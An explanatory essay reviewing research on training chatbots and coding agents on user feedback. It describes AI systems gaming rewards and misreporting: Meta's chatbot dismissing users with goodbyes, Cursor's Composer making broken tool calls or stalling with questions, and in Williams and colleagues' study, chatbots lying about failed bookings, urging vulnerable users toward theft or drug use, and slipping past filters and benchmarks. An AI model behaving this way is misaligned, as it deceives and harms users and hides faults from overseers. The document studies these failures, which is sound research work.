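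| Hearts per million prompts, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase was only about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. The experiment shows very little about what the users who sent the 998,720 prompts that received no heart thought of the aggressive version.

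The aggressive version's gain is still too big to be chance. Han and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for it is roughly 190 to 370 extra hearts per million. For the moderate version, the interval is 7 to 187, which barely excludes zero. The calculation also treats every prompt as independent, although one user can leave a dozen hearts. If that clustering makes the standard error even 8% larger than calculated, the moderate version's gain is no longer statistically significant.

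The helpfulness score fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. The helpfulness reward model was trained in the usual way for comparisons, in which the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. The aggressive version scored 0.25 below the baseline, so an annotator comparing two typical answers would prefer the baseline's about 56% of the time. Against the moderate version, the annotator would prefer the baseline's about 52% of the time. These rough conversions from averages suggest that most answers became slightly less helpful, but they could hide a small number of conversations that went badly wrong.

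The clearest change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users had given the most hearts before the experiment.

### Why the chatbot kept saying goodbye

The aggressive version sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it answered each message with a variant of "Bye! Take care". It did the same to a user who had only said "ok".

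The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often because of when people give hearts. A user might thank the chatbot and say he is leaving. The chatbot wishes him a good evening, and he puts a heart on that last message, perhaps as thanks for the whole conversation or perhaps just to be polite. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. Users' decisions to leave had led to both the goodbyes and the hearts, and the chatbot could control only the goodbyes, but the reward model learned the association and gave farewells high scores. When the chatbot then wrote four answers to a prompt, an answer that ended the conversation tended to score best, and training made such endings more common.

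The reward model's input included the preceding conversation, so in principle it could have learned that users welcome a farewell only when they are leaving. It probably had little chance to learn this, because the old chatbot rarely said goodbye in the middle of a conversation, and the million examples would have included few if any reactions to being dismissed that way.

The extra goodbyes account for very little of the gain in hearts. If replies with "bye" get hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 2% to the total, even if users like the new goodbyes as much as the old ones. Most of the 28% gain must have come from other changes, most likely the warmer tone. The goodbyes were the easiest change to notice because the word "bye" is easy to count.

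Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, a less conspicuous change that may have mattered more. In one example, a user says that the day is going badly. The baseline reply and the reply with the higher hearts score both ask whether the user would like to talk about it. The baseline reply then ends by asking what is on the user's mind, while the other adds that tough times are temporary and ends with a list of places to find support. The list could help someone in serious trouble, but a question is a more natural opening for a person who wants to talk. Few users would notice the difference, since they never see the other reply.

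Companion apps show the opposite fault at the same point in a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user, chat with popular companion apps and then say goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases the app used guilt, a teasing hint of something left unsaid, or a similar tactic to try to keep the user from leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times, and curiosity and anger drove the increase, not enjoyment. The paper does not establish how the apps came to behave this way, but most of the apps earn more when people stay longer. A developer who rewarded continued chatting instead of hearts could easily end up with a chatbot that tries to stop people from leaving.

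### Refusals and false answers

The reward model trained on hearts also gave low scores to refusals, including proper ones, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that has just turned them down. Han and colleagues tried using a safety classifier to remove the examples that caused this, but it barely helped, so they left the examples in and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. It only partly did, and the rate of unsafe answers rose by more than a percentage point in both versions trained on hearts. The rise was the same size in both, so giving hearts a smaller weight did not make the model any safer than giving them a larger one.

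The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones. Users gave hearts to factual answers they believed were correct, but they can also give hearts to wrong answers that are stated confidently. The researchers concluded that their reward model was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

That conclusion is sensible but hard to put into practice, because training on a reward can change qualities that the developer doesn't trust the reward to measure. The hearts reward also changed how often the chatbot asked questions and how readily it ended conversations, and neither is only a matter of style.

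### The case for the moderate version

Han and colleagues think the moderate version balanced hearts and helpfulness well. It earned more hearts while being only slightly less helpful, and they did not see it repeat goodbyes the way the aggressive version did. They also argue that users' approval and annotators' judgements mostly agree, since they generally found that hearts and helpfulness were positively correlated. Trying a few weights and keeping the best compromise takes little effort, and it did limit the worst behaviour here.

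The moderate version still had the problem. Its share of replies with "bye" was nearly three times the baseline's, so the lower weight was enough to produce more than half of the total increase. It also asked half as many questions. In one of the paper's examples comparing the baseline with the moderate version, a user greets the chatbot partway through a chat. The high-scoring reply says hello, remarks that it was nice chatting and wishes the user a wonderful day. Lowering the weight seems to have made the behaviour rarer without changing which replies the reward favoured.

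The paper's proposed rule of counting approval only when the helpfulness score is already high might work better here. It would count approval of a farewell to someone who is leaving, but should not count approval of one to someone who has just said hello. The paper does not report a test of the rule.

### Predicting hearts before a release

Han and colleagues also used the reward model without training against it. They had ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly for hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts. They then compared the reward model's average score for each version with the change in hearts that version had produced in its A/B test. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Ten versions is a small sample, but a standard 95% confidence interval still runs from about 0.80 to 0.99.

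This result lets a company that releases new versions often discard a version that people will like less before anyone has to use it. The authors recommend using the score alongside tests of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because it mainly captures positive tone.

The correlation shows that the reward model predicts hearts, but not that versions with more hearts are better for people. The aggressive version, which said goodbye to people who weren't leaving, would have passed this check easily, because its average hearts score was a third higher than the baseline's and users did give it more hearts.

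The correlation also doesn't show that hearts predict continued use. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly for their link with return visits, but they don't report data on return visits for the live test. They warn that retention is much harder to model than hearts, and they suspected that the goodbyes might do long-term damage. Sigerson and colleagues give some reason for optimism. Most of the specialists at their workshop thought that changes that help in the short run rarely do harm in the long run, and across 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months 95% of the time. But these comparisons mostly follow the same kind of measure over time, whereas Meta would have to infer return visits from hearts.

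The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list also resemble this case, as many involve the quality of what people are shown. Facebook, which Meta owns, once weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. A chatbot that is more pleasant but less helpful could also increase activity at first and reduce it later, though nobody has shown that this happens.

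The relationship can also break once a company starts acting on it. One workshop participant gave the example of a company that finds that people active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 goes up, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60 as well as it did. Training a chatbot to earn hearts can make hearts less informative in the same way. Meta could not have seen this in the ten versions behind the 0.95, because it had not trained any of them to earn hearts.

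### Meta's other experiments

A different Meta team did see a forecast fail under this kind of optimization. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward model was trained on paid annotators' judgments of which replies were more engaging. When the team trained version 12 too hard to raise its reward model scores, the new replies scored higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on users' conversations. Successful versions typically had win rates of 50–65%. In the A/B test, people who used the characters engaged 2.9% less. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

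Paid annotators do not protect a developer from this problem, but Nie and colleagues trusted users' reactions even less. They tried predicting hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written feedback and whether the user carried on chatting within ten minutes, but decided that none of the predictors was suitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They kept only the predictors for thumbs up and continued chatting, and used them to help choose which sample answers to train on.

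One of their reasons was the pattern Han and colleagues had found with hearts. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when they were saying thanks and good night, so the predictor scored flattery highly. Users also tended to skip the buttons when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and to press thumbs up on the final answer. The predictor therefore rated long answers above useful questions, which may also help explain why Meta AI asked fewer questions after training on hearts.

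The *CharacterFlywheel* and hearts projects overlapped, so the publication of *CharacterFlywheel* ten months after the hearts paper does not show that Meta tried hearts and then reconsidered. The last of its 15 versions went live in April 2025. In September 2025 another group at Meta, Jin and colleagues, argued for moving past "coarse binary labels" altogether and learning from what users write. Nie and colleagues optimised for engagement throughout, and their best versions raised the amount of engagement by up to 19.4% in seven-day tests. These tests measured how much people used the characters, not whether they benefited from using them.

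## Cursor's coding model, retrained on user behaviour every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, has released new versions of its own model, Composer, as often as every five hours, far more often than OpenAI updated GPT-4o. It trains each version on how programmers reacted to the previous one. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described the method in March 2026. Composer takes a request such as "add a login page", reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands. The programmer then keeps the edits, changes them or complains, and Cursor treats these reactions as implicit feedback.

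### The five-hour loop

In each cycle, Cursor records what users do with the current version's output in the editor, and turns billions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from these sessions into rewards. It then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. Before releasing the new version, the company runs offline evaluations to check that the model has not become significantly worse. One of these is CursorBench, which consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users and the cycle begins again.

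Cursor had already tried a simpler loop on Tab, its autocompletion model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so training favours showing it only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and saw fewer unwanted ones.

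The training method requires both loops to be fast. Let π(a) be the probability that the model takes action a, and R(a) the reward. The best direction to change the weights is the average of R(a) × ∇log π(a), where ∇log π(a) is the direction that most increases the probability of a. The actions in this average must come from the current model, because after an update the old actions are no longer a fair sample of its behaviour.

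Jackson and colleagues favour fresh data partly because old data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. For example, if users disliked Composer's long explanations, an update might shorten them. If Cursor then trained the next version on the old reactions, the explanations would tend to get shorter still, even if users now found them too short.

Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated coding sessions. Cursor also wants live data because a programmer is much harder to simulate than a computer. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gave another reason in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He said the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and it then tries tricks to get a higher reward.

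But simulations have advantages too. The model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, so each attempt can be judged against the others. A user's request normally yields only one attempt, and if it fails, the model may have done poor work or the task may just have been hard. Cursor therefore needs large batches of user data to average out the noise. Failed attempts in a simulation also use up only computing time, not a customer's time. As Cassano pointed out, people won't use a bad model, so live training can only improve one that is already good.

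### What the A/B test found

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes and 10% of requests had previously led to a dissatisfied follow-up, about 9.7% would do so after the change.

These gains are modest, although they could add up over many cycles. Cursor published no sample sizes or margins of error for them. The measures also resemble the signals Cursor trains on, so the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test of HH.

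### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and some of its tool calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. As a result, Composer started making invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Training could produce the broken calls without any planning by the model, although Cursor describes them as deliberate. Most valid attempts at a very hard task fail, and each failure makes that kind of attempt less likely. The probabilities of all the model's possible actions add up to 1, so other actions must become more likely. Broken calls were left out of the training data, so training never directly made them less likely, and they could become more common as valid attempts became rarer. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting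 them as failures.

Discarding data can cause similar trouble in simulated training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites researchers who left out answers that exceeded a length limit and found that answers then grew longer too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from leaving such answers out, so it kept them.

In the other reward hack, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This hack was harder to recognise because it looked like good behaviour. A programmer who asks for "a better search" could mean several things, and it is sensible to ask which.

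Suppose, as an invented example, that a good edit earns a reward of +1, a bad edit −1 and a question 0. If an edit has a 40% chance of success, it earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so the model does better by asking a question. The user's reply might raise the chance of success to 80% or leave it at 40%, but the question earns 0 either way. Training on this reward therefore encourages useless questions as much as useful ones.

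The Tab reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but this works well for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, whereas one who asks Composer for an edit and gets a needless question loses time.

In the invented example, the model would still edit whenever its chance of success was above 50%. Cursor's actual reward was worse. The company said that the incentive never reversed because of a "quirk", and that editing would have fallen precipitously if nobody had stepped in. It changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate but did not publish the details. One possible fix is to penalise questions. With a penalty of 0.3 per question, the model with a 40% chance of success would do better to edit, and asking would score higher only below 35%. Too large a penalty would make the model edit when it should ask. Cursor has separate tests for ambiguous requests and over-eager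 editing, which could help it find the right level.

Meta AI asked fewer questions after training on users' heart reactions, while Composer asked more. The causes were similar, in that neither reward measured whether a question had helped.

Asking instead of editing could also improve all three figures in Cursor's A/B test. A model that avoids difficult edits should have more of its remaining edits kept, get fewer complaints about bad code and respond faster. Cursor did not say that the tested version had this fault, but its results table omits how often each version made an edit, which would help to rule the fault out.

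### Did users expose the hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. They reason that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model, and each attempted hack becomes "a bug report" that helps Cursor improve its training.

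That argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, and a reward that did so would leave nothing to hack. Both of Composer's hacks exploited gaps in how Cursor turned behaviour into rewards, and users' annoyance could not close those gaps. For example, a programmer might have been furious about a broken tool call, but Cursor had discarded the example.

Cursor doesn't credit users with finding either hack. It says it caught the excessive questions "through monitoring", and it published a chart of Composer's editing rate over time. It doesn't say how it found the broken calls. Live use helped, because a fall in editing on real requests is better evidence of a problem than a fall on artificial tasks. But a user who got one extra question couldn't have known that the rate was changing, so someone at Cursor had to decide to track it and then recognise the fall as a fault.

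Monitoring can find hacks in simulations too. During Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and sometimes using only the terminal. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which Cursor published in May 2026, describes more ingenious cases in artificial tasks. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover deleted code. Cursor found these hacks with AI monitoring tools, without involving users, which weakens the claim that nothing in a simulation can expose a cheat.

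Rapid releases also make gradual changes easier to miss. Suppose each version edits 0.5% less often than the last. The difference between consecutive versions would not look alarming, but after two weeks and 67 releases the model would edit 28% less often. Comparing every version with a fixed older one would reveal the drift. Five hours between releases also leaves little time for hands-on trials like the one in which OpenAI's staff noticed that HH felt off.

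### Faults that appear after the feedback

Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. When Cursor tests the software around its models, it also uses a measure called the Keep Rate, which can cover a longer period. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, define it as the fraction of an agent's code changes still in place after fixed intervals. A language model also reads users' replies for signs of satisfaction. Heule and Katz treat a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent did its job, and a user pasting in an error report as a sign that it didn't.

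A programmer can easily move on from code with a hidden fault. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in a software project run by Intel. GitHub's Copilot replaced a number with a named constant that it never defined, which caused an error when the program ran. The faulty code stayed in the project for more than three weeks, so Cursor's measure would have counted it as kept an hour or even a week after the edit.

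The same study examined 302,600 code changes by five AI assistants, including Cursor, and found that 22.7% of the issues it tracked were still present in the latest version of the project. Most of the issues were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. The survival rate is a poor measure of how many serious bugs remain, but it shows that a user's decision to keep code is weak evidence that the code is sound.

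Some problems build up over many edits, even if each edit looks acceptable. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both stayed high. The researchers found that these problems then slowed later work. The projects had adopted Cursor by March 2025, a year before the company described the five-hour loop, so the study does not measure the loop's effects, but its results suggest that an hour is far too short to judge a coding tool.

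Waiting longer would catch more faults, but it conflicts with the need for fresh data. A company releasing a version every five hours would have released about 100 more by the time anyone fixed the undefined constant.

Even the immediate signal is ambiguous. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, pointed out that people sometimes accept code because fixing it is more work, so training could favour nearly right code over correct code. Cursor has reported that more experienced developers accept more of its agent's edits, so the same edit could also earn different rewards from different users.

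### The case for learning after release

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that many models should never stop learning. After a release, users' habits and software libraries change, companies change their goals, and people bring problems that the training didn't cover. A model's own actions can change the conditions it works in, as when a recommender system alters its users' tastes. If the company still receives a score for the model's performance, keeping the model fixed wastes that information. Besides Tab, their main example is Lyft, whose system for matching drivers with riders began learning from live results in 2021. The system brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue and shortened pickup times.

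Some object that a fixed model is safer because people can test it thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed model also becomes unsafe as the world changes, unless humans step in. That is a good argument for updating models, but not for doing so every few hours, because a company that retrains once a month can adapt to most changes and still have people try each version.

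Another objection is that rewards may be rare, late or missing. Behdin and colleagues largely accept this and limit their argument to systems with a signal that "can be trusted". They count acceptance rates as reliable feedback, which is reasonable for Tab, where a wrong suggestion is short and easy to reject. Lyft has an even better signal, since a completed ride is most of what the rider wanted. Composer is a harder case, because an edit that survives for an hour may still be wrong.

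Other developers can now copy Tab's method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version that records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds or makes some other edit. It would therefore record a rejection when a programmer spends 11 seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it.

### Longer tasks and later models

Cursor expects its agents to work in the background for hours before a user looks at the result. Jackson and colleagues predict that feedback will become less frequent but clearer, because users will judge a complete outcome rather than a single edit. A working feature is better evidence than one kept edit, but the user has much more code to check, and a single verdict has to cover all of it. Cassano said it gets harder to work out which steps helped or hurt the result as tasks grow longer. Cursor was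 trying to shorten its cycle at the time, but he expected longer tasks to eventually force it to lengthen the cycle again.

When feedback is scarce, developers can predict the missing reactions. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) tried this with data from more than 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Combining users' ratings with predicted ones narrowed the confidence intervals by 40% compared with a standard A/B test. The researchers used the predictions to compare agent designs. Training a model to raise the predicted ratings would be riskier, because it could learn unwanted behaviour, as Meta's chatbot did when it learned to say goodbye.

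For Composer 2.5, Cursor added feedback at the point where the model made a mistake. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a hint listing the available tools and measured how the hint changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model towards those probabilities without the hint. This can correct one bad step among hundreds, even though that step would hardly affect a reward given at the end. But the developer has to know which behaviour to correct, so the method doesn't help with faults that nobody has noticed.

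It is unclear whether the five-hour loop is still running. Cursor did not mention it when announcing Composer 2.5 in May 2026 or Grok 4.5, a larger model built with SpaceX's AI division, in July. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that the product had become Grok Build by 30 November.

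Cursor still trains on user behaviour. According to its *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the model's training data included trillions of tokens recording how users and agents work with code. The data also accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, a benchmark that had been one of the checks on every five-hour release. Cursor removed that code from the data for future models and began a larger update of the benchmark.

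## Training on simulated users who can be flattered or misled

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor trained on feedback from real customers and found the side effects afterwards. Deliberately testing how bad those effects can get with real users would mean training a chatbot to please people with addictions and then letting them talk to it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) used simulated users instead. It came out five months before OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update. The experiment is an early one on small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion weights and which Meta had already trained to be safe.

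### Repeated rounds of thumbs up and thumbs down

In each round, the chatbot talks to a new batch of simulated users. Another language model, told to take the user's point of view, rates the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers mark the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, and ignore the rest. They did not ask the simulated users for a thumbs up or down directly, because models were very bad at giving ratings as sparingly as real people do.

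They then train the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only individual answers marked good or bad, the kind of feedback thumbs buttons provide. Let r be the logarithm of an answer's current probability divided by its probability under a frozen reference copy of the model, and let z measure how far the model as a whole has drifted from that copy. KTO adjusts the model to increase σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer and σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and it levels off at a rate set by β. As a result, an answer whose probability has already moved far in the intended direction has little further influence.

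The new version then talks to new users, and the rounds continue until the average rating stops rising. The chatbot can learn only from replies it happens to produce. If one reply is slightly more indulgent than usual and gets a better rating, the next version produces more like it, and some of those will be more indulgent still. Williams and colleagues were surprised that this process overcame the original safety training within a few rounds. In their early trials, a simpler method that only trained the chatbot to imitate the best conversations led to similar behaviour, though more slowly.

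### What the chatbot learned in four settings

The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 130,000 opening situations across four kinds of conversation. At first, a harmful answer could get a high rating from any of the simulated users.

In the therapy setting, a user describes a problem such as gambling, drinking or violence, and the chatbot gives one reply. These users wanted encouragement and rated it highly, and after training the chatbot gave it to them. One user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy tickets. The chatbot called her plan clever, described it as borrowing, and advised her to watch the inventory so nobody would notice.

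In the booking setting, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or show, but its booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea. The researchers probably made these tricks easier to find, because they told the chatbot that the user would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, and the error messages included an instruction not to suggest booking afterwards. But the chatbot had the same instructions before training and rarely misbehaved, so the ratings must have caused most of the change.

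In the advice setting, simulated users are unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking or online bingo. Another model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead after reading the chatbot's reply. Users who go ahead have a good experience and tend to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot could therefore raise its score by getting users to go ahead, and it learned to leave out the drawbacks.

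In the political setting, the chatbot learned to infer the user's views from the question and agree strongly with them, however extreme. The change was smaller here because the original model already agreed with users a good deal. The chatbot gave particularly harmful answers to only one of the four simulated political groups.

Some of these habits carried over to other settings. For example, a chatbot trained only to give advice on risky actions also lied consistently about failed bookings.

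### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Not everyone in therapy wants encouragement to drink, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy experiment with two kinds of user. Most rewarded the chatbot for telling them the truth, but a vulnerable minority rewarded it for approving of what they wanted to do. The chatbot also received notes about each user, like those a chatbot's memory feature might store. The notes on the vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes on the others implied that they made their own decisions.

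Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving well with the rest. It was about as harmful to vulnerable users as when they made up a much larger share.

The researchers illustrated the difference with two versions of the same man, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of losing his job through tiredness. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, it told him he needed a small hit to get through the week. When they described him as willing to examine what his addiction was doing to his family, it urged him not to relapse and suggested exercise or meditation. (This version of the chatbot had trained with 10% vulnerable users.)

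A simple calculation with invented scores shows why training leads to this split. Suppose a thumbs up counts as +1 and a thumbs down as −1. Most users give candour a thumbs up and validation a thumbs down, and the vulnerable 2% do the reverse.

| Chatbot's policy | Score from the 98% | Score from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid with everyone | +1 | −1 | 0.96 |
| Validates everyone | −1 | +1 | −0.96 |
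| Candid with the 98%, validates the 2% | +1 | +1 | 1.00 |

A chatbot that is candid with everyone already scores 0.96, and it can gain the last 0.04 only by treating vulnerable users differently. That gain is small because it is averaged over all users, only 2% of whom are vulnerable. In a conversation with a vulnerable user, validation scores two points more than candour, which is as large as candour's advantage with everyone else. The 2% share makes these conversations rare in training but does not reduce how much the chatbot gains in each one.

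The post *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, which has the same title as the paper, argues that the number of vulnerable users probably matters more than their share. A language model can talk about Paris even though Paris makes up far less than 5% of its training text. A popular chatbot would have plenty of examples from vulnerable users. If one in a hundred of the 560,000 ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania rated a single answer, that would be 5,600 ratings.

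The chatbot also needs a way to distinguish vulnerable users from the rest. Let p be the probability that a user is vulnerable, given all the information available to the chatbot. With the scores above, the average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, for validation and 1 − 2p for candour, so validation scores higher only if p is above one half. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the odds start at 1 to 49, and a cue must be more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among the rest to raise p above one half. The notes in the experiment were such a cue, because the researchers had written them to differ between the two groups. Real users seldom come with such a clear label, although many reveal a great deal over a long conversation.

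Follow-up experiments tested other cues, with half of the users vulnerable. In one, the only difference between the groups was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the chatbot learned to target the red group even faster than it had learned from notes about gullibility. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to identify the vulnerable users during the conversation. It gave harmful replies to 75% of the vulnerable users, but also to 20% of the others. A chatbot therefore needs no concept of vulnerability to target vulnerable users, only a cue that correlates with it. These results are weaker evidence about the case where only 2% of users are vulnerable, because even a weak cue is worth acting on when half of them are.

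Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. A model in training usually has no information about which rater will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters have in common. When users give the feedback, the model can use their messages to infer what the person rating its answer is like.

### Safety data and a second model as filter

Williams and colleagues expected ordinary precautions to prevent most of the harm. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour from two public collections of human judgements about harmless answers into every round. This made little difference, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. One likely reason is that the examples contained nothing like the notes on a gullible user, so the chatbot could learn to be safe in the conversations they covered and still do whatever earned high ratings elsewhere.

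The second precaution was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations before training and remove those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. The researchers tried a plain question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point harm scale on which anything above 2 was rejected. They also tried using the rejected replies as bad examples instead of discarding them, as Cursor did with its broken tool calls. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best and none eliminated it.

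In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll describes a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival. The chatbot replied that watching subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter film. This is arguably worse than the lie, because users who are talked out of booking may never suspect anything, whereas they would eventually discover that they had no ticket. Carroll compares the process to whack-a-mole. Reporting an error still led to low ratings, so blocking one way of avoiding such reports encouraged another.

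The filter didn't flag this steering as harmful, even though its input included the failed tool call and its instructions explicitly described hiding an error as deceptive. It was similarly unreliable in the advice setting, where the harm came mostly from what the chatbot left out.

In the therapy and political settings, the filter did recognise the harmful replies, but the chatbot learned to produce them anyway. Suppose a reply warning a man about his drinking gets a rating of 4, and one that only sympathises with him gets a 6. Both are harmless enough to pass the filter, and training on them moves the chatbot from warnings towards sympathy. It can keep shifting until its replies are harmful, because the filter removes harmful replies from the training data without penalising them. The researchers reported in a post that the share of therapy conversations the filter rejected eventually approached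 100%. If this explanation is right, a developer has to remove harmful examples from the data and also make sure that users don't consistently prefer the slightly worse of the acceptable ones.

Counting rejected replies as bad examples should add the missing penalty, but it didn't fix the problem in the experiment. A developer would notice if the filter rejected nearly every reply. But if only 2% of users were vulnerable, the rejection rate might never rise much above 2%, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

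The same filter could instead check replies before users see them. It would have blocked most of the harmful replies about therapy and politics, but not the subtler ones about bookings and risky actions. A listener at Carroll's talk suggested training a model to identify vulnerable users and excluding their ratings. This would work in the invented example, because a chatbot that was candid with everyone would then earn the maximum score. Carroll found the idea interesting because the traits that made a user vulnerable sometimes appeared in the chatbot's reasoning, but he had not tested it.

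### Why the standard tests barely moved

Williams and colleagues ran three public tests on the trained models. The first measures whether a hint from the user changes a model's answers to 1,070 quiz questions. The second measures whether its comments on 210 arguments, poems and maths solutions become warmer when the user says he likes the work. The third measures how toxic its completions of 400 unfinished sentences are.

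Test scores often did not change, even for models trained entirely on vulnerable users. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were the same as before training. The model trained to give advice on risky actions scored as less sycophantic as it became more harmful. Adding safety data also improved the therapy model's scores without making it much safer, so a developer who relied on the tests would have thought the precaution had worked.

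The tests missed the behaviour mainly because their prompts lacked the cues that trigger it. A quiz question contains no sign that the user is gullible, so the model answers as it would answer most people. Even a random sample of real conversations could miss the problem, because failures with 2% of users barely change the average score.

A commenter on the post suggested running the tests with the notes on vulnerable users included. One of the researchers guessed that this would produce much more sycophantic and toxic answers and thought it would be easy to check. He also expected periodic tests on each user's stored memory to be practical but to miss some harmful behaviour, as the filter had. Including user notes in tests is promising when the developer knows which traits to include, but developers wouldn't think to test for a cue such as a favourite colour.

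Outsiders have an even harder time finding the affected users, because they can't search the company's conversations. Carroll told The Washington Post (*Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind*, 2025) that only the companies could detect harm confined to a small fraction of users. Most chatbot conversations are private, whereas posts and views on social media are at least partly public.

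Reading the model's reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either. The researchers asked some trained models to write out their reasoning before replying, which they had not done during training. In that reasoning, the models nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one extreme test, the notes included a warning that thousands of doctors were certain the user would die if he took methamphetamine. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, in one case reasoning that the doctors were wrong. It occasionally wrote openly about exploiting the user, but more often a monitor looking for bad intentions would have found reasoning like that of a confident but mistaken therapist. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these examples don't establish that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

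### How much the simulation can show

The researchers built the harmful preferences into the simulation. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the rating model that a vulnerable user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The experiment therefore shows what training does when such users exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are or how real ones would rate a reply.

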